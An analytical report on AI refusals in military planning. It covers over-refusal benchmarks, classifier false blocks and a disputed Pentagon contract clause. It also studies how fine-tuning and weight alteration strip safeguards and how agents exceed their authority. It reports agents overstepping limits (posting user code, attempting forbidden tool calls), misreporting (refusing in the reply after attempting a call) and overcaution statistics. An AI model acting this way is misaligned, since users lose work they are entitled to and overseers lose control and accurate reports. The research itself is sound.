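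Some of the failures were partial refusals. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but gave specific details on making the injection safer. A planning model that declined to draft the depot order but listed the depot's coordinates would fail in much the same way.

Performance was worse in long conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the time (±14 percentage points) without a system prompt, and 94% of the time with one. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The company also found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. This may be the document's most relevant finding for an approval rule. Failure rates can also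 be higher when users deliberately try to evade refusals than when they make ordinary requests.

A model that almost never refuses harmless general questions can still refuse harmless specialised ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign requests, although there were only 12, each run five times. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro each refused 0.6% of all the prompts, but a different framing of the prompts raised their rates to 35.6% and 86.7% respectively.

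Refusals are hard to count accurately. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a search for stock refusal phrases with judgments of the replies. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judgments gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judgments gave 11.5%, because the model words its refusals more conversationally and the search missed some of them.

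### Tests on military questions

Lawful military requests often concern killing people, and general test sets are a poor measure of how models handle them. EdgeRunner AI, a US company that builds military models, therefore made its own test, which FitzGerald and colleagues describe. US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without using AI. They aimed for realistic questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse.

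Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a judge model decided whether the reply was a refusal on safety or policy grounds, a deflection that avoided the question, or an admission that the model lacked the information. The researchers had first tried using only a judge model, but its own safety training interfered, and it marked many full answers as refusals. They counted blank replies separately because these probably came from filters around the model. Selected results, leaving out the rare cases of missing information, were as follows:

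| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
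| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Turning on reasoning doubled Grok's refusals, so more reasoning before an answer doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising legitimate requests. The refusal rates are high partly because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, and soldiers would also ask many other kinds of questions in an ordinary working day. The companies have since released newer models. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general models refuse too much, but that doesn't explain such large differences between models.

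By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the highest refusal rate among 21 models was 1.7%. The test has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One asks when an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians may go ahead.

The question format probably explains much of the gap. Choosing between A, B and C commits a model to less than writing out a method, and Johns and colleagues had reviewed their questions to avoid violent content. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine of their twelve categories, yet it answered more of EdgeRunner's questions than any other general-purpose model. A refusal rate for "military questions" is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the questions. The few refusals in ARMOR tended to be on serious questions, such as when troops may engage or how they must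 treat detainees. Terms like "hostile intent" seemed to trigger them.

Both tests measure how often models refuse legitimate questions. Neither includes a request that a model should refuse because an officer has not approved it, so a model that never refused anything would get the best possible refusal score on both.

### What classifiers add

A classifier backs up the main model's refusals. It scores how likely a text is to break a rule, and the software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Whoever runs the classifier can move the threshold or replace the classifier without retraining the main model.

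If the model and the classifier each missed 1% of violations, and their misses were independent, only 0.01% would get past both. The misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same false statement of approval could cause both to miss a violation. Using both also increases wrongful blocks, because a legitimate request has to pass each check.

Classifiers can be very thorough at catching what their developers built them to catch. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged all the examples of harmful cyber activity. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and says the classifiers will continue to block some benign work. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* gives a sense of how often classifiers block benign requests to a related model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a public test of over-refusal, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another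 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the wrongful refusals.

Wrongful refusals affect specialists most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions on a standard exam-style test but 26.05% on an expert-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to defeat, so the problem may shrink over time.

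Claude Fable 5 had a similar problem after its release. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In another test, which used long tasks, evaluators saw refusals on about 35% of tasks. In that test, the system passed flagged questions to a less capable model mid-task and noted the switch only in a separate log, so an analyst reading just the reply would not have known. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut such switches on biology questions by about 85%. Retuning can achieve this much once a developer has enough examples of legitimate use, but a developer may never see those examples for classified military work.

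### Why military users ask for fewer refusals

Violations are rare in most workplaces, and that makes even an accurate filter irritating. Imagine a headquarters that sends 10,000 requests, of which 10 break the approval rule. Its filter catches 99% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else:

- correct refusals: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- wrongful refusals: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

If a model correctly refuses 10 requests but also refuses about 100 of 10,000 legitimate ones, only one refusal in eleven is right. It would wrongly refuse about 34 legitimate requests at the 0.34% over-refusal rate that Anthropic measured with a system prompt, and about 2,600 at the 26.05% rate that its researchers found for expert chemistry.

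Ten of every eleven refusals the staff see are wrong, and some come when they are in a hurry. A strike that a refusal prevented is much harder to notice. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate query, and they want military models that refuse nothing. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), an earlier paper on one of the company's models, attributes refusals to requests that a model can interpret as harmful or ill-intentioned, which could be right for everyday consumer tasks.

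That argument is sound for questions about explosives or terrorist tactics. Someone who asks about them on a public website is more likely to mean harm than a bomb-disposal officer, so a model should refuse the same questions less often on a military network. The argument is weaker for approval rules, because vetted officers can also skip a step. A hundred one-minute delays take up less than two hours of staff time, whereas one unapproved strike can kill people. But a delay during an attack can also lead to deaths, so the balance depends on the task.

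The developer could raise the threshold for refusing until the filter wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate requests, about 90 fewer than before. The number of the 10 violations that would then get through depends on D, defined earlier as how far the inputs of violations differ from those of legitimate requests.

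## What fine-tuning for military work does to refusals

A developer who wants fewer refusals on a military network will probably train the model further. This changes the weights that hold everything else the model has learned, including any rule requiring human approval. Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals unintentionally. A customer who holds the weights can remove refusals without asking the developer.

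### Why further training can overwrite a refusal

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on maintenance reports and staff memos, and none of the examples calls for a refusal. The same weights produce the memos and the refusals, so training that improves the memos can also alter the refusals. If the model stops refusing, this training won't correct it, because no example rewards a refusal.

Let L(θ) measure how badly a model with weights θ predicts the new examples. One small training step of size η changes the probability of refusing a request x by roughly

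change in P_refuse(x) ≈ −η ∇P_refuse(x) · ∇L(θ)

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. If changes that raise L also raise the refusal probability, the product is positive, and training that lowers L also lowers the refusal probability. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is near zero and the refusal probability barely changes. A developer can't easily tell which will happen by reading the examples.

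Refusals seem especially vulnerable to fine-tuning because they depend on a small part of the model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in that activity largely controls whether a model refuses. Cao, Lyu and colleagues build on that finding in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). In their example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to lay out a plan after a short round of training on 1,600 general instructions with helpful answers, none of them related to bank robbery. The same amount of training on school mathematics left the refusal in place.

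### Side effects of harmless fine-tuning

Researchers have known about this since at least 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Training on common, harmless datasets weakened the models' safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful examples did.

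Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale and with newer models. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The type of training data mattered a great deal. For seven of the models, they used a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and ran it three times on each dataset:

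| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

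Changing all the weights weakened refusals more, and it did so in all 18 models trained this way. They complied with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests, up from about 1% to 3% before the training. Repeating the same training on the same model with a different random starting point also changed harmful compliance, by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

A mission model would probably need to follow a wide range of instructions from staff, so its training data might look more like Alpaca or Dolly than like an exam. That would put it in the riskier group, but the type of data isn't a reliable guide. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K made a Llama model substantially less safe, while the same model's refusals survived that dataset in Cao and colleagues' tests. Different training settings or ways of scoring safety may explain the conflict. A headquarters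 that ordered a fine-tuned model couldn't assume from either result that the model's refusals were intact.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that separates the two using the original model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The models still distinguished harmful requests internally, but the distinction had less effect on their replies.

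This could make a model somewhat easier to repair, since a developer may only need to reconnect the distinction to the refusal. A probe might also serve as an alarm after refusals have weakened. But a probe for harmful requests would help little with an approval rule, because approved and unapproved strike orders can be equally violent.

Much of the damage also comes early. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them in the first eighth of the training. Keeping a military fine-tune short would therefore limit the damage less than one might hope.

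A developer can protect refusals during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* describes a method that preserved them much better than ordinary fine-tuning did on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The method may reduce the model's ability. In a harder test, which used harmful material to fine-tune a Qwen model, the protected version answered 63.5% of the mathematics problems correctly and the unprotected one 72.5%. Such a method also works only if the person running the training chooses to use it.

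Unlike most of these results, the only published measurement on a military model shows almost no drop in refusals. EdgeRunner AI built its 20B model by fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. On the veterans' 221 questions, FitzGerald and colleagues found that the original refused 97.0% of the time and the military version 96.7%. So military fine-tuning does not have to erode refusals. The comparison could hide some weakening, because a model that refuses nearly everything may become less inclined to refuse and still give the same answer. The questions were also legitimate, so the remaining refusals were ones the company wanted to remove.

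### Mission models and the "minimal refusal rates" document

A developer that deliberately lowers refusals for a customer has more control over the result. It can build on its original safety training and adjust the penalties for wrongful refusal and wrongful compliance separately for each kind of request. For example, it could make a model refuse far fewer questions about explosives without changing how it handles child abuse material.

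Anthropic announced Claude Gov in 2025 as a group of models for national-security customers that refuse less when they handle classified material. That change is sensible, because a document with secret markings may well be a leak on a public website but is ordinary work on a classified network. Reducing the refusals triggered by a document's markings is also a much smaller change than reducing refusals in general.

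*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a military product from OpenAI, to GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT Mil runs on sensitive but unclassified data and supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. It is hard to tell from the announced features, such as file handling and custom chatbots, whether OpenAI changed the model's refusals.

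The best public evidence about refusals in OpenAI's classified work is a contract document whose status both parties dispute. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described records that the news site had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One was a version of OpenAI's contract labelled "P00003", which expanded a summer 2025 prototype deal worth up to $200 million. This version required OpenAI to test and improve "Mission Models" for work on national-security problems. It defined these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify the problems or the kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

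OpenAI denied that it had accepted this definition. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the department had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The records leave some reason for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. When the site asked whether the document with the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because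 the department needed more time to investigate.

A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full account and later stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. It is unclear whether the government has since released the correct version.

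The later contract, which OpenAI signed on 27 February to cover classified networks, doesn't settle the question. It has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, and OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models with minimal refusal rates, so the dispute is about whether the company agreed. OpenAI's denial covers every contract it has ever signed, while the Pentagon's covers only active ones and would be true even if an earlier signed version had included the phrase. The drafting explanation is still plausible, because contracts often go through several versions and a records office can easily release the wrong one. Nobody could infer from the deletion of the phrase how often the delivered model refuses, since OpenAI could lower refusals without a clause requiring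 it.

### What a minimal refusal rate would mean

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She was also troubled that companies were deciding on guardrails in war at all, whether strict or loose, because she considers those decisions the state's obligation.

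The phrase can also describe a model that wrongly refuses less often. The over-refusal tests described earlier showed that commercial models turn down many legitimate military questions, and a customer who wants fewer refusals may only want answers to those. Even FitzGerald and colleagues, who hold a strong version of this view, argue for removing only the behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. Protections against harassment or the exposure of personal information, for example, could stay.

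The wording of the definition fits both readings, because a refusal rate lumps right and wrong refusals together. If v is the share of requests that break the rules, t the share of those that the model refuses, and f the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, the overall rate is

R = v·t + (1 − v)·f

In the headquarters from the earlier example, 10 requests in 10,000 break the approval rule. A model that catches 99% of violations and never refuses a legitimate request has a refusal rate of 0.099%. A model that catches no violations and refuses one legitimate request in a thousand has a rate of 0.0999%. Under a contract that required only a minimal refusal rate, these two models would count as equally good, although the second doesn't enforce the approval rule at all.

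Khlaaf's worry therefore seems justified as a criticism of the drafting, even if the Pentagon wanted only to eliminate mistaken refusals. When violations are this rare, nearly all the refusals a developer could eliminate are mistaken, so an honest effort to meet the target would start with those. But the easiest way to meet it is to suppress refusals indiscriminately, which the definition allows.

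OpenAI describes a more selective approach. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Evans said the company's tools support legitimate national-security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced". He did not say whether those refusals come from the model's training or from other safeguards. OpenAI also says engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be involved in the classified work, so someone from the company could at least see how a mission model behaves in use.

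### When the customer holds the weights

Armed forces can avoid negotiating over refusals by starting with a model whose weights are public, but how often the resulting model answers depends heavily on which one they choose. FitzGerald and colleagues tested two of EdgeRunner's military models on the veterans' questions. The 20B model answered 3.0% of them, while EdgeRunner Medium, built on a model from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7%.

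EdgeRunner then altered the weights of the 20B model to suppress refusals. The share of questions it answered rose to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. A version that answered 93% of the questions scored 14% lower on the military tasks. The losses varied by subject. At an intermediate setting, scores on one set of combat-medicine questions stayed the same, while scores on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16%. FitzGerald and colleagues consider altering the weights in this way a stopgap and would rather train a military model without the unwanted refusals from the start.

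Some researchers have tried to build models whose safeguards survive this kind of treatment. The idea is to prepare the model, before release, for changes that someone might make later. In *A Few Steps Further*, a survey of fifteen such defences, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) write the aim of one common family as minimising

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ·L_c(θ)

Here δ is a later change to the model and Δ is the set of changes that the developer has prepared for. L_align is low when the model is safe and useful, L_c is low when it is capable, and λ sets how much capability counts. The developer looks for weights that stay safe under the worst change in Δ. But somebody who holds the weights can keep training until the total change falls outside Δ. Other defences try to make the model lose its abilities if anyone trains it on harmful material. An armed force might be reluctant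 to buy such a model, in case routine retraining made it lose its abilities.

Early results were encouraging. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and tested it on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using 24 to 26 simulated attackers for each subject. The paper concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible. It also reported that protection depended on how the attacker trained the model and on which attacks the developers had simulated.

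Zloczower and colleagues recount that Qi and colleagues later overturned conclusions about TAR and another defence by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, found that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

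Two groups have since run large tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most harmful version of each that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a test of general ability. They rated replies to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully helpful), and every model reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Smaller trials on larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores. All these scores are worst cases from a deliberate search, so an ordinary customer would probably do less damage.

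The defences made little difference. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama with TAR was somewhat safer in the worst case than the undefended model, by 0.12 points on the same scale. But it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model, and only part of that drop was due to answers in the wrong format.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker trains a model for longer. They applied six defences to four models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. On Llama-3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527 for harmfulness, and the undefended model scored 0.528. One defence kept Zephyr's score at or below 0.069 throughout, but that version started with much lower general ability than the ordinary Zephyr, and longer training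 might still have broken the defence.

Defences seem to work better against mild tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited the amount of training and made 98% of the data harmless, a carefully tuned defence cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help an armed force that wants to keep its safeguards and worries about a few harmful examples slipping into its training data. It would not stop an organisation that had decided to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough training, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, and estimate that even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars. Whoever holds the weights can also switch off filters that run outside the model.

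Leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training is a more durable safeguard, because there is less for anyone to recover. Casper and colleagues report that this works fairly well for whole scientific subjects but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. The developer can't protect an approval rule this way, because the planning software has to be able to draft strike orders that have been approved.

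### Whether a narrow approval rule could survive

A model can refuse less in general and still enforce human approval. A developer could train a mission model to answer nearly every question about weapons, tactics and explosives, but to withhold a strike order whenever the input contains no statement of approval. Such a model would have a very low refusal rate. If the Pentagon wanted both fewer mistakes and reliable approval, it would have good reason to ask for one.

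No published test yet shows that a rule like this survives military fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues, *RefusalGuard*, Hossain and colleagues, and Zloczower and colleagues measure how models respond to harmful requests. FitzGerald and colleagues measure refusals of legitimate requests. None of these studies tests whether a model still distinguishes between the same order with and without approval after fine-tuning.

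A narrow rule would probably be more fragile than the refusals these studies measured. Models learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from an enormous range of text, but they might learn to tell approved orders from unapproved ones from only a few thousand examples late in training. Military data could also accidentally train a model to break the rule. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on old strike orders, each paired with the request that led to it. If officers approved those strikes by telephone, the written requests contain no approval, and every example trains the model to draft an order when the request shows none.

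A developer who noticed this could fix it by adding the approvals to the examples and including unapproved requests paired with refusals. The rule might then last better than a general refusal, because the new training would keep reinforcing it. EdgeRunner's experience with its 20B model also suggests that refusals can survive military fine-tuning almost unchanged if they are strong enough in the original model.

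It is also unknown whether suppressing general refusals would remove the approval rule. If both depend on the same direction in the model's internal activity, a customer who altered the weights to get answers about explosives could accidentally disable the rule. Users could think the altered model had improved, since it would answer more of their questions and still draft every approved order correctly. Training the model to ask for the missing approval, instead of declining, might keep the rule separate from general refusals, but that would also need testing.

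## What happens to refusals when the model runs inside an agent

An approval rule that survived fine-tuning would still have to work inside the planning software. A person chatting with a model usually reads each reply before acting on it. In an agent, software receives most replies and acts on them, and it may call the model dozens of times for one task.

### One pass through the loop

An agent starts with a goal, such as preparing strike options for the vehicle depot. The scaffold then repeats a few steps:

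1. It sends the model the goal, the system prompt, a list of tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, a command in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its settings.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. It calls the model again with the longer record, until the model reports that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit.

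A person can approve a plan before the first tool call, approve individual tool calls before they run, or inspect the finished work at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the last arrangement as dominant, with agents running from start to finish and users looking only at the result. Checking at the end works for a draft report, which an officer can still correct, but it is too late for an order the agent has already sent.

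Approval of single tool calls usually comes down to a setting in the scaffold:

| Setting | What the scaffold does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Holds every tool call until a person approves it | Most questions concern harmless searches, so people may stop reading them |
| Ask for some tools | Holds calls to the tools on a list and runs the rest | The list may leave out a tool that matters |
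| Never ask | Runs every call | Only the model's own output can prevent an action |

An agent that makes 30 searches and sends one order would generate 31 questions under the first setting and one under a well-chosen list. Whoever administers the scaffold can change the setting without any sign of the change appearing in the model's input.

Some scaffolds also give the model a tool for asking the user a question. This resembles an approval step, but the model has to call the tool, so it depends on the model's training just as a refusal does. When the scaffold itself holds a tool call until a person approves it, ordinary code stops the action whatever the model outputs.

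### Five calls and no decision

Developers often split a task into several calls, each with a short instruction and only the data it needs, because this is cheaper and easier to test. The planning software might handle the depot like this:

| Call | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A day of drone and patrol reports | A summary that mentions twenty trucks beside a warehouse |
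| Match | The summary and written descriptions of enemy equipment | "Fuel trucks, probable supply depot", with a location |
| Rank | Forty such matches and a scoring guide | An ordered list with the depot at the top |
| Pair | The top entries and a table of available units | The depot next to a missile unit within range |
| Format | That pairing and a message template | A completed message |

Other software then forwards the message to the missile unit. Nobody has asked the model whether to strike the depot. The decision results from two pieces of ordinary code, one that passes the top of the list to the pairing step and one that forwards the message. Both may have been sensible when written. Perhaps messages used to wait in a queue for an officer to read, and a later team removed the queue to save time.

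Refusing one of the early calls would be a mistake, for the same reason as refusing the analyst's target list. If the model treats all five calls as legitimate, it will refuse them about as often as it refuses legitimate requests in general. At the 0.34% that Anthropic measured for one of its models, the chance of a refusal somewhere in the five calls, assuming independence, is

1 − 0.9966^5 ≈ 1.7%

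and it is the same whether or not an officer has approved the strike.

The formatting call is the natural place for an approval rule, because its output is an order. A developer could train the model to leave the message unfinished unless the input contains an approval, which might have caught the missing queue. But many developers would fill in a template with ordinary code, which is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and then no model would handle the order. Sending the whole history with every call, along with a description of where the output goes next, would give the model more information, but this would still depend on the developers knowing that the queue was gone.

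Researchers have a similar difficulty when they score agents. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) acknowledge in *Mind the GAP* that checking tool calls one at a time can miss harm that only the full sequence of calls produces.

### Approval as text from other software

The formatting call receives an approval only if a program writes it into the input. The model can't check whether this statement is true, and in an agent several programs may handle it first, any of which can change its meaning by accident. An officer might approve the depot for further surveillance, and a database with a single approval field would pass this on as "approved". Or the officer might approve a ranking at 09:00, and the software might rerun it at 09:20 with new reports and keep the old approval attached to a list the officer has never seen.

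A related problem in computer science is the "confused deputy", a program that holds authority on behalf of many parties and ends up using it for a party that lacks it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for office agents, treats tool-using models as a modern example. It also argues against judging agents only by their final decisions, because two agents may both decline an unauthorised request even though only one checked the authorisation before opening the protected records.

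The model may write the approval itself. Tools often have a field for an approval number, and the model fills in the fields of every call it makes. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool call as unsafe if, among other things, it left a required approval field out or empty. In real use, checking only that the field is filled would give little assurance. The tool would have to look the number up in a record that the model can't edit.

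### Long tasks and lost instructions

A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call. When the record of a long task grows too large, a scaffold may have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. The summary can easily omit an instruction such as "check with the colonel before anything leaves this cell", because the instruction has no bearing on the work during the hours before anything is ready to leave. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

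Conditions may be even easier to lose than whole instructions. "The depot is approved once the market next to it has closed" could be shortened to "the depot is approved". The same risk arises when an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, which may receive only a short message from the first.

Putting the rule in the system prompt solves much of this problem, provided the scaffold sends the full prompt with every call. It doesn't help with orders officers give during the task, and tests offer little guidance on how often agents lose such orders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within their authority, but they gave each run five minutes and say their tasks don't represent long delegations.

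### Refusals in chat and refusals with tools

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, provided early evidence of how models with tools respond to harmful requests. According to Cartagena and Teixeira, its developers found models "surprisingly compliant" and noted that a model could refuse after several tools had already run. Cartagena and Teixeira also describe another early study, in which a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people rewrote the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

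*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reran AgentHarm's harmful requests on three open models to find out which part of the agent setting affects refusals. Describing the model as an agent made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 94.1% of the requests in chat and 96.3% with the agent wording. Refusals fell when the models received tools, and fell further when their instructions told them to act.

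Gupta and colleagues measured how often a refusal in chat carries over. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools. They then looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and counted how often the same model made an unsafe tool call on the matching version:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
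|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Part of the gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools mentioned the tools by name. Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped some models far more than others, cutting Llama's figure from 37% to 11% but Mistral's only from 25% to 23%.

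The researchers also measured activity along an internal direction that earlier work had linked to refusals. This activity fell in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe calls, mostly because the models made no tool call at all. Refusal training seems to carry over only partly to tool use, and strengthening refusals afterwards may simply make an agent less useful.

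These are fairly small or old models. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six larger ones in February 2026, with requests for actions that the user had no right to, such as exporting patient records. The figures give the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call:

| Model | Plain system prompt | With safety instructions | With encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
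| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude's lead came mostly from not using tools. With the plain prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs where they did use tools, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This matters for a planning agent, whose job is to use tools. The effect of the prompt matters too, because a developer who wants a thorough agent might well tell it to use its tools freely, without thinking of this as a safety setting.

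A refusal in the final reply was also poor evidence that the model had not attempted a forbidden call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted one in 79.3% of the runs that ended with a refusal. Some of these calls may have been exploratory steps before the model refused, but a staff officer who read only the reply would think the model had refused without attempting any.

In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulation in its reasoning but still tried to read four passwords, reasoning that it should "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Separate software blocked the calls. But if a model is less careful because it assumes another safeguard exists, its restraint will be weak even in a scaffold that has no other safeguard, where that restraint is most needed.

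The gap also appears in models that process images, as a military system would need to do. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that every model in its main tests refused harmful requests less often with tools than without, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of failing to refuse without tools, at 13.6%, and that rate rose to 18.1% with tools.

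All of these tests use requests that a model can recognise as harmful from the text. A missing approval is often harder to spot, so there is no reason to expect models to do better at enforcing an approval rule.

### Whether agents stop and ask

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing approval. They collected 44 real cases of agents that had exceeded their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, a user tells the agent to consult a forum about a programming error. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts the user's code on the forum without authorisation. The researchers ran four models in three scaffolds at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs.

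The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The tasks came from known failures and the sandbox deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. It also counts only the violations that the researchers had specified in advance. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). For some models, it depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Testing a model in one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave in the Pentagon's.

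Agents overstepped more often under ordinary task pressure than under malicious instructions planted in the data, at 23.5% against 17.6% in matched tasks. In military use, tired staff and awkward deadlines may likewise cause more skipped approvals than enemies, who are the focus of military security work.

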